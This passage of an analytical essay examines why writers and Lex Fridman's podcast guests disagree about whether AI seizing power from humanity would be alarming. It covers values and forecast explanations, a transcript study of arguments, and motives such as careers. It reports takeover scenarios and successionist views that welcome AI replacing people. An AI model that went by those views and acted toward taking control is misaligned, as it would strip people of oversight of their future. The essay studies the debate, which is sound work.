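Earlier sections discussed nine of the eleven writers in the table below. The other two are Gregory Conti and Roman Yampolskiy. Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, argued in the magazine Compact in 2026 that AI could soon surpass people at every kind of thinking, and that humanity would then lose "the driver's seat of history". He wants to pause the development of the most advanced systems. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that nobody can control a superintelligent AI, and that even if people survived, they might live under it like animals in a zoo. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) reconstructed his argument from an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

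In the table, human agency includes humanity's collective power over its future. The middle column lists writers who expect AI to take power unless people act to prevent it. A question mark means the placement is doubtful.

| | Expects AI to take power | Expects people to keep power |
|---|---|---|
| Values human agency for its own sake | Aguirre, Conti, Yampolskiy (?) | Crawford, Hoffman, Andreessen (?), Ngo (?) |
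| Does not | Sutton, Hanson, Faggella, Barnett (?) | No clear case |

Aguirre, Conti and Yampolskiy are alarmed. Sutton, Hanson and Barnett also expect AI to become more powerful than people but are calm, which supports the values explanation. Crawford, Hoffman and Andreessen seem to share Aguirre's attachment to human agency but are much less worried than he is, which supports the forecast explanation. No one here represents people who don't expect humans to lose power and wouldn't much mind if they did. This is probably mostly because such people have little reason to publish an essay about it.

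Four placements are doubtful. Yampolskiy calls the loss of control a danger, but he may not have said explicitly that powerlessness would be bad in itself. Andreessen dislikes the idea of people living on state payments, but he hasn't discussed whether he would mind AI running the world if everyone had a job. Barnett cares about the freedom of individuals, including artificial ones, and much less about the power of humanity as a whole. Ngo's forecast was hopeful, but the possibility that he was wrong alarmed him. His row is also unclear because he worried more about what AIs would value than about who would be in charge.

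Some people can't be placed in the table. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told Fridman that scenarios of sudden extinction by AI are implausible. He expects progress to be gradual, with guardrails improving as they did for jet engines. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He clearly expects people to keep power, but these views don't show how he would feel if they lost it. Nor do Cowen's forecasts about jobs show how Cowen would feel.

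The support for the values explanation is weaker than it looks, because we inferred some writers' values from their reactions to AI succession, which those values are supposed to explain. Much of the evidence that Sutton doesn't value humanity's collective power, for example, is that he is calm about losing it. We need evidence of each writer's values from some other subject. Crawford's account of progress as growing control over our lives is mostly about harvests and disease. Andreessen's remark was about welfare policy, and Aguirre objects just as much when a company uses an obedient machine to take away people's power. Hanson's view that people never chose most of the changes that made the modern world is about history. For Sutton, the closest thing is his remark that ordinary citizens have little influence over nation states, but he made it while defending succession.

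### What humanists fear losing

Conti wouldn't be reassured if Crawford's forecast came true. He recently gave Claude some historical sources and nudged it towards an article he was planning to write. Within minutes it came close to the conclusions he had meant to argue for, and he found this "phenomenally deflating". He writes that until now, people couldn't get discoveries without producing discoverers. He expects a future with more science but few or no scientists, and he thinks we would lose something we valued more than the results.

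Conti's argument depends on the difference between a vocation and a hobby. A surgeon finds purpose in his work because he believes he is healing the sick. If he operated only to feel purposeful and didn't care whether his patients recovered, he wouldn't get the feeling. Conti, borrowing from the philosopher Jon Elster, treats purpose as something we can have only as a by-product of aiming at something else. Once a machine can operate better than any surgeon, a person who insists on operating himself is pursuing a rather selfish hobby.

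One objection to Conti's argument is that most people already know that others do their job better. A village doctor doesn't despair because there are better doctors in the capital. But those doctors aren't available to her patients, so the village still needs her. An AI that could treat everyone at once would be available to them, so Conti's argument has real force in that case. It has less force where people want a human being for her own sake, as children want their parents.

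In Crawford's future, people set the goals and AI does nearly all the work. A woman who directs 100 assistants has plenty of agency, but by Conti's standard she has deprived herself of the chance to solve anything. So Crawford and Conti could agree on every detail of the forecast, including that people stay in charge, and still disagree about whether to be alarmed. They differ over values other than agency, since Conti prizes effort and mastery, which people can lose without losing any power.

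That makes the values explanation too narrow as it stands, because it covers only whether people care about agency, and humanists care about several things that AI could threaten separately. A humanist who mainly wants people to be healthy may welcome a future that Crawford would fear, and Crawford may welcome one that Conti would fear.

### Alarm on behalf of the universe

Some people are alarmed without being humanists in any of these ways. The table lists Faggella among the successionists, but he would be horrified by most of the AIs that a race between companies might produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried about a future full of technological marvels but with nobody to enjoy them. Two of Fridman's guests similarly argued that AI or some other technology could wipe out every conscious mind, and that a world without consciousness would have no value.

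None of these arguments depends on a special attachment to human beings. An impartial thinker can be alarmed because a successor might have no experiences, might be cruel, or might use the galaxy's resources for something worthless. So we can't infer from someone's alarm that they value human agency.

But the impartial thinker would have no reason for alarm if AIs were conscious, kind and much happier than we are. A humanist like Aguirre still would, because people would have lost control of their future. At present no one can show that any AI meets the impartial thinker's conditions, so both have the same practical aims and can sign the same petition against a reckless race. They might not find out that they disagree until someone builds an AI that seems to meet those conditions.

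Faggella is calm about a worthy successor and alarmed about an unworthy one, so whether he counts as "alarmed" in the table depends on which he expects. A full test of the values explanation would have to hold constant both what the AI is like and whether it takes power.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Truong and colleagues tried to measure what people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk. They collected 463 transcripts of Fridman's podcast, up to April 2025, with 408 speakers, including Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc. Three AI models did most of the analysis, summarising what each guest had said about AI and rebuilding it as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers and wrote the final version.

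The models sorted premises into five kinds: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. If a guest's chain of reasoning had a gap, the models added an unstated premise that would make it coherent. For example, someone who says "AI will take our jobs, so we should slow it down" has left out the premise that losing our jobs would be bad.

This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, of which 82 were about extinction and similar catastrophes. The models rated 26 of these 82 as optimistic and 43 as pessimistic. Truong and colleagues compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, and 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs contained a real disagreement. In each pair, the models looked for the root disagreement, the earliest point where the two chains conflict for a reason that doesn't depend on another conflict.

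The root disagreement was over a claim about causes in about 37% of the pairs, a forecast in 27%, a present fact in 19% and a definition in 17%. It was over a value judgement in only about 1%, although value judgements made up 15% of the premises. In a revision dated 29 September 2026, which covers episodes up to number 493 and 1,943 conclusions, 40% of the root disagreements about existential risk are over causes, 26% over forecasts, 19% over facts and 11% over values.

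Both sets of figures seem to favour the forecast explanation. The disagreements over causes are mostly about whether engineers can design AI to be safe or whether dangerous behaviour will emerge that no designer could foresee, and a person's answer largely determines whether they expect people to keep control. However, the share for values is about nine times higher in the revision, which is a good reason not to put much weight on either figure. The pairs also overlap. All 1,072 come from 69 conclusions, so one guest with an unusual argument can affect dozens of pairs.

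A more serious problem is that this method would often miss the difference in values that is supposed to explain who is alarmed. The reconstruction of LeCun's argument has 12 premises, none of which is a value judgement. Yampolskiy's has 31, including five value judgements. The models added all five, including the premise that it would be bad for humanity to become powerless. They traced the disagreement between the two men to whether anyone can control advanced AI. LeCun doesn't expect humans to lose control, so he never had to say whether he would mind, and someone who wouldn't mind could make the same argument.

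Guests left more than 90% of the value judgements in the data unstated. Truong and colleagues suggest that speakers leave such premises out because they regard them as obvious or uncontroversial. That explanation is reasonable for the premise that killing everyone would be bad, but riskier for the premise that powerlessness would be bad, since some people in this debate think it could be fine.

Guests do express these values when they talk about succession directly. Truong and colleagues group the arguments about existential risk under several broad questions, including whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They found 20 optimistic chains of reasoning on this question and 16 pessimistic ones. The most common optimistic argument was that superintelligent AI could solve threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic argument was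 that people would become obsolete and AI would take over the dominant role on Earth.

Four guests made the less common argument that machines could carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died, and they welcomed this prospect. Two guests made almost the same forecast, that machines can repair themselves and will outlast us over cosmic time, but the models classed it as pessimistic. If these classifications are correct, the two groups differ mainly over whether to welcome that future. In another less common argument, a guest reasoned that an AI that wiped out humanity would probably do so for some higher purpose, so a biological catastrophe that killed everything would be worse.

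These are only a handful of arguments, but they suggest that averaging over all talk of existential risk can hide a disagreement about values, because most of that talk is about whether a catastrophe will happen. Fridman's guests, 88% of whom are men, are also not a representative sample. Truong and colleagues didn't study progress writers as a group, so their figures can't explain why writers such as Crawford and Sutton disagree. Finding out would take a survey that asked all of these writers to assume a comfortable but permanent loss of human power and say how bad that would be.

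### Whether succession is a comforting belief

All of this assumes that people's values help cause their calm. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which treats successionist beliefs as a comfort to worried AI builders, raises the possibility that the wish to be calm often comes first, and that some of those builders then found values to suit it.

Critics of the essay object that we could explain almost any belief this way. Cowen, for instance, has reportedly suggested that fear of AI appeals to people who enjoy feeling that they possess a momentous secret. Few people who fear AI would accept this as a reason to stop worrying, so they shouldn't treat Kulveit's explanation as a reason to dismiss successionists. Critics also object that many people reach their views by thinking hard about consciousness and value. If we attributed every such view to a need for comfort, we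 would have to distrust nearly everything anyone believes, including Kulveit's theory. Another complaint is that people who explain their opponents' views this way rarely make predictions that anyone could check.

Kulveit replies that most successful ideas spread for obvious reasons. People stop at red lights, for example, because the rule keeps them alive. Successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve a practical problem, so he thinks its spread needs a different explanation. He doubts that good arguments explain it, because questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He also says that hardly any philosophers endorse successionism.

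He is right that these questions are hard, but humanists can find profound-sounding reasons for their position too. The philosopher Shiller defended replacement in 2017, when few people worked at AI companies and might have felt guilty about it, and Moravec did so in 1988. The idea can't have originated as relief from distress, though such relief may have helped it spread later. One way to test this would be to ask people the same questions about succession before they joined an AI company and again a few years later. If their values had moved towards succession while their forecasts stayed the same, Kulveit's account would look much stronger.

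People can also find comfort without changing their values. Some people decide that death gives life its meaning, which resembles successionism, but many more accept that they will die and then think about something else. Someone who has done this with AI would still say, if asked, that humans losing power would be terrible, but her calm might lead an observer to wrongly conclude that she didn't care.

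### Careers and money

People whose income depends on AI have a motive to play down its dangers. Nvidia sells most of the chips that companies use to train advanced AI, and slower AI development would probably reduce its orders. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Dario Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But Amodei also runs an AI company, as do Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who agreed with his proposal to slow down.

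OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a similar warning in September 2026. He wrote that this was a time for "extreme caution" and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (The Straits Times, *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*). If people's financial interests determined their views, we wouldn't expect this from someone whose career depends on building these systems.

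A cynic could answer that a slowdown may suit the companies in the lead, especially if their rivals have to slow down too. Pachocki wants slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards, which would also bind OpenAI's competitors. Commercial interest less easily explains why David Robinson left OpenAI after working on safety transparency there for over three years. He thought the company dealt with dangers only after they appeared, and that he couldn't change this from inside.

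The podcast study provides weak evidence about careers. Among Fridman's guests, technology executives were a little less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Optimism had no clear link to profession. People from the media, the arts and government were considerably more pessimistic than academics, and AI could threaten the livelihoods of many people in those fields.

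People who are alarmed can have interests at stake too. Conti's alarm comes partly from the afternoon when Claude nearly wrote his article. One of Fridman's guests argued that talk of extinction comes from men in science who are used to being the cleverest person around and can't bear the competition. That may be true of some of them, but neither their motives nor Huang's profits affect how likely extinction is.

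A person's salary may well affect how likely she says a disaster is, but we need to know what she would count as a disaster, and that requires other evidence. Huang was rejecting a proposal about the pace of development, and he also said that if AI experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". Altman's support for a slowdown doesn't show whether he would accept a good successor.

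### Differences of outlook

Collier and Crawford nearly reverse the pattern we would expect from a simple version of the values explanation. Collier describes herself as an altruist and more or less a utilitarian, so she has no obvious reason to care about human power beyond its effect on people's welfare. Crawford, the enlightened egoist, treats growing human agency as the heart of progress. Yet Collier is more worried about AI. She could still value agency for its own sake without having said so, but something else probably explains why their moods differ.

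Crawford thinks the two movements differ because effective altruists worry about what could go wrong with a new technology, while people in progress studies are excited about what could go right. He suspects this difference is one of temperament and "extremely difficult to get underneath via rational argument". If he is right, both sides may be choosing their forecasts, and perhaps some of their values, to fit their temperament.

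He also thinks the two communities treat uncertainty differently. Many effective altruists believe that people can and should assign a probability to almost any claim. The progress community is more likely to say there are too many unknowns, and to refuse to give a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. This is a problem for the forecast explanation, because someone who won't give a number isn't predicting that people will keep power. She may be calm only because she has no forecast to be alarmed by.

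Collier answers that risks from AI aren't unknowable in this way. The main arguments are about how existing technology might perform over the next few years or decades. She says that calling this unknowable amounts to claiming we can't tell whether we are heading for a vast transformation or for centuries of business as usual. In her view, people who think the case for danger is weak should say so and argue about the evidence.

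Neither Collier nor Crawford puts much trust in long chains of calculation. Collier recalls an old essay in which Bostrom suggested that people might need to build advanced AI sooner, so that it could protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford considers this a good example of how hard it is to predict the details that matter. But he has since estimated roughly when there will be 100 AI assistants for every American, so he evidently thinks some features of the future are predictable. If he can forecast the number of assistants, he should be able to say something about the chance that they will stop obeying people.

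Crawford and Collier also make different assumptions about progress. Crawford says that effective altruists tend to regard progress as almost unstoppable, so the most anyone can do is slow it a little and use the extra time to prevent extinction. People in progress studies regard it as fragile, because most periods of invention in history were short and they think the present one is already slowing. Someone who thinks progress is fragile will see a pause in AI as a danger, because progress might never recover, while someone who thinks it is unstoppable will see the pause as a precaution that sacrifices little. The two could agree about the value of human agency and about how likely AI is to take power, and still disagree about what to do.

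They also differ in how much they trust people to fix mistakes. Crawford thinks effective altruists often want educated experts to run things, whereas he would let many people try things and see what works. Like Hoffman's iterative deployment, this approach helps less with mistakes that people can't undo. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether losing power to AI would be such a mistake. Collier says careful regulators have been good for aviation, but she also calls the overregulation of nuclear power in America a terrible mistake and fears that her own side could repeat it.

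She also offers a historical explanation for the optimists' mood. When people in the progress movement describe the future they want, she hears echoes of the 1950s, with its space race and great industrial laboratories. But most of the inventions that shaped modern life, such as electric power, cars and radio, came between the 1880s and the 1930s, when people were often frightened. She thinks the confidence of the 1950s came from stability. On this view, optimists may be calm partly because they admire changes that people have already got used to.

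Who people spend time with probably also affects what alarms them. Collier wrote her side of the exchange from an office that, by her account, she shared with about half of Berkeley's AI safety community. Crawford had come from the technology industry and then spent several years among people who write about steel and vaccines. If they had traded professional circles ten years earlier, each might now have the other's worries without having changed their mind about what makes a human life good.
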